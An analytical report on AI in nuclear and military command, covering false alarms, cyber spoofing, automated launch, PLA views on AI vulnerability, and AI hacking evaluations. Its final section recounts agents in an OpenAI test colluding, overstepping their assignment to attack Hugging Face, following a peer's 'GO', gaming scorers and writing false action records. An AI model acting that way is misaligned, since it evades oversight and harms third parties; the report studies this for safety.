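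The officers also had long experience of false alarms, which gave them good reason to doubt a new one. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, nearly two a week, and none turned out to be an attack. But 147 alarms without a disastrous mistake are only enough to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of such a mistake was below about 2 percent per alarm. The true chance may have been far lower.

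An enemy could also benefit if officers got used to disbelieving warnings. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. Brown similarly told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning. An enemy planning a first strike might therefore want to cause several false alarms beforehand.

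### The case from cyber vulnerability

The broadest official warning came from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Its 2013 report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, drew on 18 months of work and more than 50 briefings. It concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Its evidence included exercises in which Pentagon red teams, using attack tools available on the internet, disrupted or completely beat US forces.

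Those findings concern military networks in general and are more than a decade old, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear command. Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal* said only that nuclear weapons systems "may be vulnerable". The board considered it impossible to protect every military system against the best attackers and recommended protecting the nuclear deterrent first. Federal News Network reported that a later task force advised that new nuclear weapons should not be "networked by default".

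In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis look more directly at the launch decision. According to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*, they consider methods including manipulated data, jammed communications and spoofing, and think successful spoofing could hijack decision-making. In *Cyber Armageddon* (2018), however, Unal writes that such an attack would take extraordinary capabilities that only a state could have, including a way into closed networks.

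In slides on his book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2021), Herbert Lin of Stanford University separates two dangers that call for different remedies. One is an attack that stops the United States from using nuclear weapons when it has properly decided to. The other is escalation by mistake. An enemy might break into a network for a non-nuclear purpose, such as disrupting conventional forces, and the United States might take this for the start of a nuclear attack. This is a particular problem where the same satellites or communications serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

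Human control mainly helps prevent escalation, because a president or general can ask what the intruder was after, wait, or telephone the other side. It does not help get a blocked order through to a submarine, and requiring a person's order gives the enemy something to block. Much of the cyber literature therefore supports stronger and more separate networks, with human control as one safeguard among several.

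### What governments have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the most detailed American promise, which is to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

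A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control, but it expired without becoming law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 instead contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

| Text | What it covers | Does it give hacking or spoofing as its reason? |
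|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | No, though it separately promises to protect command systems from cyberattack |
| US bill on autonomous nuclear launch, 2023 (not passed) | Launching a weapon and choosing its targets | No |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | Safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the need for human action | Not directly, though a check on orders also guards against forgery |

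The commitments would limit what some hackers could do, but they are weak evidence that fear of hacking produced them. Governments also have the legal and practical motives that apply to conventional weapons.

The difference in scope matters more than the shared phrase "human control". A military could let AI write the entire warning assessment and still honour the US-China statement, as long as a person gave the order. The American review also covers informing the president, but it doesn't say how much a person must check or what independent information they must use. A later administration can also replace it, because it is a statement of policy.

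The promises don't appear to have gained much detail since. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) still calls for agreements that turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI was being integrated without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it. The group wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that account for AI.

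### The case for an automatic response

Like a drone, a nuclear force can lose contact with the person in charge. If a surprise attack killed the president or destroyed the communications, a launch order might never arrive. An enemy who expected this would have less reason to fear retaliation.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin warn that faster attacks leave leaders too little time to detect, assess and respond. They suggest that the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *Strangelove redux* (2019), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes their description of a system with "predetermined response decisions", meaning that leaders would choose the response in advance and the machine would judge whether the conditions for it had arisen. Five years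 later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they call such a system a partial answer and point to the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation after a strike on its leadership. The system checked for signs of an attack, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If those conditions held, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

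Some accounts of Perimeter leave out the officers. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article reposted by Reader Supported News, describes the missiles as launching once the sensors detected an attack. The National Security Archive calls the system semi-automatic, and an August 2026 article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in War on the Rocks says it passed launch authority to a lower-level official. Perimeter is therefore a better precedent for delegating to people than for letting a machine decide. Russian commanders said in 2011 and 2018 that the system still existed, though outsiders can't easily check this.

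Automation also gives an attacker a new target. If a system treats silence from the capital as evidence of an attack, someone could mislead it by jamming or hacking the capital's communications. Perimeter's other conditions and its officers made it harder to mislead this way. Without the officers, an enemy would need to fool only the sensors and software.

Such software would need a very low error rate. At the warning rate of 1979 and early 1980, it would face about 98 possible threats a year. If it mistook one in 100,000 of them for an attack, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was that low, testers would need to run it on about 300,000 realistic alarms without a single mistake.

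Survivable forces and communications solve much of the same problem without this risk. Hart and Goldwater expected that after a first strike the United States would depend on whatever survived, mainly aircraft that had taken off in time. Airborne command posts can carry officers and the equipment to transmit orders. Missile submarines at sea are hard to find and can retaliate hours or days later, so a president who trusts them has less need to act on an uncertain warning.

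Leaders can also delegate authority to people in advance. President Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and British prime ministers leave handwritten instructions in the safes of missile submarines in case the government is destroyed. Delegation allows more people to start a nuclear war, and some may do so by mistake or without permission. But officers who have lost contact can look for other evidence, such as whether radio stations are still broadcasting, and can take longer when they are unsure.

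These measures don't fully answer Lowther and McGiffin's argument. Land-based missiles can't move out of the way, and messages to submarines still have to get through. The best response to those weaknesses is to add independent routes for the order, which would also help against a cyberattack.

A state might also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens to imagine Russia attacking Estonia and threatening a nuclear strike if NATO stepped in. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence when a machine controlled the threatened strike. Most participants' views didn't change. The researchers also warn that hackers could break into such a system,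 and they are among the few cited here who give hacking directly as a reason against automated launch.

### A human decision based on AI's warning

Requiring a human to order a launch offers limited protection if AI produces the warning. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told President Carter that the warning system had to be partly automatic because missiles fly too fast for people to combine the sensor readings unaided. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that advances in AI could improve how the US system processes, verifies and presents information. All three uses could help an officer under pressure, but they also affect what the officer can check.

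In June 1980, officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's false totals. A modern system might replace both with a single message, such as "Mass attack, 98 percent confidence". The reconstruction of the 1980 alarms describes a hypothetical screen of this kind and notes that calling NORAD might not help if its staff didn't know how the AI had produced the warning. Automation bias would make the officer even less likely to object.

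If the satellites and radars each falsely indicate a mass attack in one alarm out of 1,000, independently of each other, both will do so in only one out of a million. But if both sets of readings pass through the same AI model before anyone sees them, an intruder who corrupts that model can make them appear to agree.

A corrupted model could also make the opposite error and attribute signs of a real attack to sunlight or a faulty chip. The president would then not be asked to decide on a response until the missiles landed.

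The repairs of 1980 suggest a better way to use people. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts and stopped using missile counts in its test messages. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After the changes, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors. An equivalent rule for AI would keep some sensor readings separate from the model and give officers the time, training and authority to act on those readings when they conflict with the model's output.

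## Chinese military writing on the vulnerability of AI

Chinese officers and defence engineers describe most of the attacks that worry their American counterparts, including sensor deception, data poisoning and the jamming of links. Some conclude that commanders must stay in control. Others want to attack the same weaknesses in enemy systems, or want China to make its own chips and software. Only the first of these responses limits autonomy, and those who argue for it seldom give enemy interference as their main reason.

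### What "intelligentized warfare" means

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. "Mechanization" means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers, and "informatization" means connecting them through computers and networks. "Intelligentization" means using AI to interpret the data they produce and to speed up decisions. This last stage prepares the PLA for intelligentized warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, choose a response and attack. In 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization.

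Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes an expectation that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become normal, with officers and AI complementing each other rather than machines deciding alone.

It is unclear how official the idea is. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, dates its adoption as doctrine to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, published by China's National Defense University. But Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), writes that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war. A university's strategy book can shape what officers learn, but unlike a directive, it doesn't bind the people who design and test weapons.

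### Two surveys of the journals

Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence industry staff wrote 16, and academics outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 gave no affiliation or came from elsewhere. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

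Many Chinese military authors had serious doubts about the reliability of AI, although some American accounts portray a Chinese military with few qualms about using unreliable AI. These authors warned that models trained on too little data are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that an enemy could contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms. Some pointed out that a larger store of data is harder to protect, and that a military may not know whether an enemy has already entered its network. PLA-affiliated authors writing in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review* cited a 2011 cyberattack on US drones at a Nevada air base as proof that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable.

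China also lacks combat data because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. Some authors complained that exercises are a poor substitute. Others noted that enemy deception makes it hard to label battlefield data correctly. For example, an inflatable tank that fools a drone could end up labeled "tank" in a training set without anyone hacking the dataset.

In the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) report that PLA authors worry about backdoors and about attacks on computing centres and power plants. Researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a way to rate how vulnerable the army's own AI systems are. Two other authors, Zeng and Li, expected fake signals, maps and videos, and wrote that AI might only "change the nature of the fog of war".

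| | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020–2022 | January 2024–July 2025 |
| Articles | 130, of which 59 on obstacles | More than 100 |
| Selection | Database search for AI together with weapons or deterrence | 16 journals with PLA links |
| Attacks discussed | Adversarial examples, poisoned data, tampered algorithms, jamming | Backdoors, malicious code, fake signals, interference with data links |
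| Risk of escalation | A concern for most authors cited | Little attention |

The studies' findings on escalation differ, perhaps because of how the articles were chosen. Bresnick's search terms included "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which favour articles about how wars start and spread. Interest in escalation may also have changed between the periods the studies cover.

Both studies found concern about corrupted AI, so it is probably common among Chinese specialists. Neither study shows how much influence these specialists have, and Bresnick makes no claim about it. He also counted a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that China was weak in it, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it may count some routine requests for research as admissions of weakness.

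### Keeping commanders in control

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, published one of the clearest Chinese statements in favour of human control. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities on a par with people's. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

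Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, write that AI "must remain subject to human control". Their first reason is that people might misuse it "in moments of passion or impulse". They add that AI will always have some bias and need oversight because people train it. They also predict a thicker "artificial intelligence fog", but attribute it to AGI's unpredictability and opacity and to people's inexperience with it, not to hackers. They end by urging readers to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI, which is more a reason to prepare defences than to have humans approve each strike.

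Rong and Hu also acknowledge that the deterrent effect "will be greatly diminished" if a military refuses to let AGI fire weapons, but that allowing it means machines decide who lives and dies. They leave open whether a military should allow it.

Another *PLA Daily* article, from April 2025, comes closer to arguing that a person can catch a deception. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), the *PLA Daily* article warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the machine. This resembles the American proposals to test operators and machines together. Defense One reports no results showing that the training works.

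Other authors argue for human control on grounds of responsibility. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote with a co-author that AI can't take responsibility for its actions, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable. Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences, said in 2024 that authority over life and death should stay with people. As in British doctrine, neither argument depends on the risk of enemy interference.

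The PLA has a particular reason to doubt that its officers would catch a deception. Its own list of their weaknesses, the "five incapables", includes trouble judging a situation independently and handling the unexpected, and officers need both skills when a system gives them false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA might use advanced AI to make up for weak commanders, but those commanders would be the least able to tell when an enemy had corrupted it.

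### Enemy AI as a target

Chinese military authors also treat the vulnerability as an opportunity. In May 2025, *PLA Daily* described "counter-AI warfare" as an attack on three things at once, according to Defense One:

- **Data:** troops feed false or corrupted examples to the enemy and change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors.
- **Algorithms:** they use specially made inputs to exploit a model's weak points, for example by sending it on a fruitless search.
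- **Computing power:** they strike data centres and links, or flood the enemy's computers with electronic noise.

The PLA already trains to exploit targeting mistakes. In a night exercise at Zhurihe, a desert training ground, one side's artillery fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting showed as enemy guns, many of which were decoys. Firing gave away the attackers' own positions, and the exercise controllers ruled that they had lost more than half their firing units. This explanation of the result comes from the winning commander, and the decoys might also have fooled people reading the same sensors without AI.

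Spending is firmer evidence than articles. Breaking Defense (2021) reported on a study of PLA purchasing records, nearly 350 of which concerned AI. Many of the AI projects were meant to weaken American systems, for instance by adapting radar jamming to its target or feeding programs unusual inputs to find flaws. Chinese companies now sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, and software that tests AI models by attacking them.

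AI could also improve deception. Chinascope describes a system that generates realistic false targets to mislead an enemy's radar, communications and guidance at the same time. If it worked, checking one sensor against another would be a weaker defence, because all the sensors would show the same false target.

Chinese authors have good reason to expect the United States to try to deceive China's own AI systems. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* advises Washington to invest in deception in response to China's interest in AI surveillance.

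Little of this writing supports keeping a person in the loop. A military that plans to deceive enemy AI should want its enemy to delegate as much as possible, though if the deception worked, it would have reason not to do the same. Defense One reports that Chinese training covers both deceiving enemy machines and spotting errors in China's own, but the planned remedy is better training and testing, which need not mean less delegation.

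### Foreign chips and domestic software

The case for domestic technology is less prominent in Bresnick's sample, where only a few papers stressed the need to develop semiconductors at home, mainly to provide the computing power needed to process large amounts of data. The sample is a poor guide to current opinion on this point because most of the papers appeared before October 2022, when the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China.

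The most detailed complaint came from the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance. He wrote that it would be "impossible" for Chinese companies to obtain the best foreign technology, and asked for state funding, which would benefit his industry. He was worried about losing access to good parts, not about foreign suppliers hiding backdoors in them.

Chinese authorities have also raised the question of backdoors. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned the US chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. The regulator is a civilian body and the dispute came during a trade conflict, so the episode is weak evidence of what the PLA fears. China may also have little choice but to use foreign chips for now. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick describes the country as still dependent on foreign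 semiconductors for its most advanced AI.

China has better alternatives in software. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Using a domestic model removes the danger that a foreign vendor will withdraw or quietly change it, which is much like the danger the Pentagon saw in Anthropic. Poisoned data remains a danger wherever the model was built, because an enemy can publish material in the open sources used to train it. According to Recorded Future, a state-owned defence institute applied in December 2024 for a patent on training a military language model with open sources as well as secret intelligence.

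### Technical worry, Party control or foreign readers

The journal articles seem mostly to express real technical concerns. Their authors wrote in Chinese for other specialists and suggested detailed remedies, such as learning methods for small datasets and networks that trust no user by default. Some of the details are also embarrassing, so they are unlikely to have been invented for foreign readers. For example, authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data is still on paper. Censorship and self-censorship probably remove the harshest criticism, so the actual doubts may be greater than the published ones.

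The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army is another plausible motive for limiting AI autonomy. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024) describes the PLA as struggling to balance political control with technological progress. A weapon that an enemy could redirect, or that acted unpredictably on its own, would threaten that control. But direct evidence is scarce. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggested that PLA writers may take it for granted. In a party-controlled army, "human control" could also mean that senior commanders set the terms of an attack, rather than that a junior operator may refuse a strike.

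Foreign readers seem to matter most in official statements. On 11 March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of AI. The ministry's statement, published in Chinese and English, calls for people to keep the leading role in military AI and criticises its use to seek "absolute military dominance". The English version adds the statement's most specific promise, that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version doesn't include this clause, which a translator may have added for emphasis.

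It is harder to tell how far articles in *PLA Daily* reflect official views. Its readers are mainly soldiers, but anyone can read it, and Wang and colleagues note that Chinese news media may leave out awkward weaknesses. Editors check its articles against the positions of the army and the Party. A published warning about dependence on AI is therefore probably acceptable to senior officers, though it does not have the force of an order.

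English readers may see more of the striking passages in this writing than of the ordinary ones, because translators and journalists select what to present. The translator of Rong and Hu's article chose it because it was unusual, and found no visible follow-up to its discussion of losing control of AGI. Defense One quotes only short phrases from the *PLA Daily* articles, selected for a story about deception. The translator of Rong and Hu's article also used AI and then edited the result, and notes that an earlier partial translation contained errors.

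### Swarms and jamming

The newspaper that printed Rong and Hu's warning also prints enthusiastic articles about autonomy. In 2024, Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District described cheap drones that divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences. Two writers from an air defence brigade imagined software that would assign each target to a weapon and complete the attack on its own. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

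An operator could hardly approve every strike by such a swarm, since spending 30 seconds on each of 200 targets would take 100 minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that PLA researchers expect swarms to fight one another without continuous human oversight. The research is at an early stage, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the PLA had put this kind of cooperation between machines into practical use.

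Bresnick reports that several Chinese authors feared losing contact with drones through jamming. Some therefore wanted more autonomy, as its advocates in Ukraine do, while others preferred to improve the link, for example with radios that adapt to interference or networks that reroute messages when a drone is lost. Later PLA research covers both autonomous decisions and the detection of interference in data links. In their forecast for the year, Pei and Shi (2026) of the National Defense University expect drones to become smarter and operate more in swarms, and "algorithm confrontation" to become more important. They therefore expect both more reliance on algorithms and a greater threat to them.

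### China's position at the United Nations

China's diplomatic positions leave room for autonomous weapons. It has affirmed with the United States that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its position on conventional weapons is looser. In April 2018, its delegation told a UN expert group in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, China described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

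None of the five characteristics concerns vulnerability to hacking or deception. Jamming is relevant to one, because a drone that has lost its link may be impossible to recall. But a drone that attacks only vehicles it identifies as tanks and doesn't retrain its model in flight lacks at least two of the five. China could field such a drone, even if an enemy could fool it with a painted truck, and the drone still wouldn't fit China's own description of the weapons that should be banned.

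## AI systems as the attacker, or as the source of the failure

American and Chinese military writers mostly worry about a hostile person outside the system who tries to deceive it or break in. In two developments in 2026, the attacker was itself an AI system. AI models completed simulated attacks on computer networks without human help, and in July a group of AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself) broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

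### Network attacks carried out by AI

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the test, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

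AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. The newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A 30 percent success rate is useful to an attacker who can try again, since five independent attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

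AISI also estimates how long hacking tasks can be, measured by the time a human would need, before the best models' success rate falls below 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI had too few long tasks to measure by how much.

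A military network should be harder to attack than the networks in these simulations, where the model starts with access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent the other four.

On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI might overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses within months (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, 2026). In September, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the US military's cyber defence, said that delayed maintenance had left its networks in "potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of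 Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026) adds that he blamed AI for a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities, presumably because it finds old flaws faster.

Officials have said less about weapons. General Joshua Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that state-sponsored hackers probe weapons systems as well as networks, but he was not describing attacks by AI.

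### Fewer connections or faster defence

The servers that plan a small drone's missions and distribute its software resemble a company network much more than the drone's own computer does. An intruder who controls an update server could reach every drone it serves. AI hacking therefore strengthens the case for limiting how many weapons depend on one network. It does less to strengthen the case against onboard autonomy, because a drone that carries everything it needs has no connection to attack during the flight.

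People may also remain important in attacking weapons. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that once both sides have similar AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider threats and operations against computer-controlled machines. Weapons are such machines, but the Cooling Tower result suggests that AI is getting better at this kind of operation too.

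The Pentagon's main public response has been to automate its defences. Katherine Sutton, its cyber policy chief, said that fixing flaws in "weeks to days" would no longer be acceptable and that AI could do it in minutes or seconds (Breaking Defense, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expects tools that patch software without human oversight to become more standard (Defense One, 2026). Cyber Command has also set up a task force to get commercial AI models onto top-secret networks faster (The Decoder, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*).

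In cyber defence, fear of hacking is speeding up delegation to AI. Delegation can't move as fast in weapons, because the Pentagon still requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to critical functions. If a model writes a patch in one minute and the review takes three days, the weapon stays vulnerable for three days. A commander can disconnect the weapon from the network in the meantime, but only if it can still fight without it.

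The Army is also seeking autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber capabilities, so its senior review would not cover these agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test, with reduced safeguards, of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found ways to communicate on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that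 hosts AI models and datasets.

Nobody ordered the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent held back for that reason until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

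More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, though some refused. About 95 percent of the attackers ran the same research model, so the incident resembles a common-mode failure that needed no enemy to trigger it. It also supports Scharre's point that identical machines are more likely than people to fail together.

There is little doubt about the main events, since OpenAI admits them and the investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts. The details are less certain because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts.

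The incident is only indirect evidence about weapons, because the agents were taking a hacking test and a detector that labels tanks cannot plan a break-in. The closest military parallels are the hacking agents the Army wants and any agent with broad access to a command network.

OpenAI attributes part of the failure to missing safeguards. In tests, the setup it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by 100-fold or more. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it ran these tests after the break-in and had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, such a reduction would still leave ten, and one could share its discovery with the rest.

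CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the intrusion as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the match between a system's goals and its owner's. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

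### Which safeguards assume a loyal system

A weapon that attacked outside its orders would count as a failure under Directive 3000.09. But the directive's security clause concerns interference by "unauthorised parties", and the weapon's own software is not an outside party. A safeguard against a system with wrong goals must work without that system's cooperation.

| Safeguard | What it does against an enemy | Does it restrain a system with wrong goals? |
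|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Blocks forged orders | Rarely |
| Anti-tamper design | Protects a captured weapon's software and codes | Only if it also stops the system from changing itself |
| Limits on time and area | Cap the damage | Yes, if separate hardware enforces them |
| Human approval | May catch a deception | Yes, if the system can't fire without it and the person has independent information |
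| Recall link | Stops a deceived weapon, unless the enemy jams it | Yes, if a separate device can disarm the weapon |

Authentication can prove who sent an order, but it doesn't prove that the sender had the right to give it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some of the OpenAI agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signing made their unauthorised cooperation more reliable. Signed human orders might have stopped the agent that obeyed "GO", but only if something outside the agent had enforced the signature check.

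**Anti-tamper design** includes casings that erase secret codes when someone opens them and chips that run only approved software. These measures protect whatever software the military installed, including software with wrong goals. The approved-software check can still stop a system from rewriting itself, but it has to run on hardware the system can't reach, because the system could otherwise tamper with the check. Some OpenAI agents have replaced part of the software that carried out their commands.

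**Limits on time and area** are more dependable when they are physical. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes at 100 km/h can't travel more than about 33 km, whatever its software does. A boundary enforced by the drone's own software works only if that software does what its operators intend, and one that depends on GPS is also vulnerable to spoofing.

Software agents are harder to limit in this way. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with a much larger computing budget, so the work continued past the first agent's limit. Activity fell sharply only after many agents stopped at once on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

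Human approval works best when the system physically can't fire without a signal from a person, but that person still relies on what the system reports. Wijk and colleagues found false records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent. These cases were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people, but an operator would have trouble with a false record whatever its purpose. Requiring approval for strikes also doesn't prevent other harmful actions, such as breaking into another network.

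A recall link has the same weakness if it relies on the weapon's main computer to carry out the order to return. A separate receiver can disarm the warhead without the main computer, but it still needs a signal, and the recall order must be authenticated.

### Harder to jam, harder to recall

A better radio or a fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming and also makes recall more reliable. Onboard targeting instead lets the drone continue after its owner can no longer stop it. Some captured Russian V2U drones are an extreme case, because they had no modem through which to receive a command to stop.

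Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, jamming cuts the link to 800 of them, and officers discover that the drones' shared model is choosing the wrong targets. If the drones are built to keep going without a link, the officers can recall only 200. If each drone disarms itself when it stops receiving a regular "continue" signal, all 1,000 stop. But when the model works properly, the same rule lets jamming end 800 missions.

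Terminal guidance is a compromise because the drone cannot be recalled for about a minute, rather than for the rest of the flight. But separate hardware would have to stop the drone from going on to other targets, since a system with the wrong goals could ignore an instruction not to.

### Wartime haste and wartime habits

War could make it more likely that a military loses control of its AI. In a textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that races create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. They mean competition in general, but war is an extreme form of it. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. An army in the middle of an offensive would find it much harder to stop using a model it relied on. The Pentagon's counter-drone guidance already treats delay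 as an operational risk.

The opposing argument is that armies learn in war to distrust everything, though published defences of this view seem scarce. Armies verify orders, separate their networks and give each unit only the access it needs. These habits might have interrupted the July attack, which depended on shared infrastructure, exposed credentials and instructions from peers with no authority.

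Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* gives this view some indirect support. She argues that military AI doesn't create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerabilities compared with existing cyber risks. If so, familiar security practices should still help, though her claim concerns cyber risk rather than systems with wrong goals.

The argument about haste has better evidence. Stanton's account of decades of delayed maintenance suggests that the US military doesn't always follow the practices it is supposed to.

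Secrecy can also hinder the response to a security incident. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know what the activity meant. Military rules that restrict information to those who need it could widen such a gap. Limiting what each system can reach would help against both hackers and software that acts against its operators, but rebuilding networks to do this takes time, so an army would need to start before a war.
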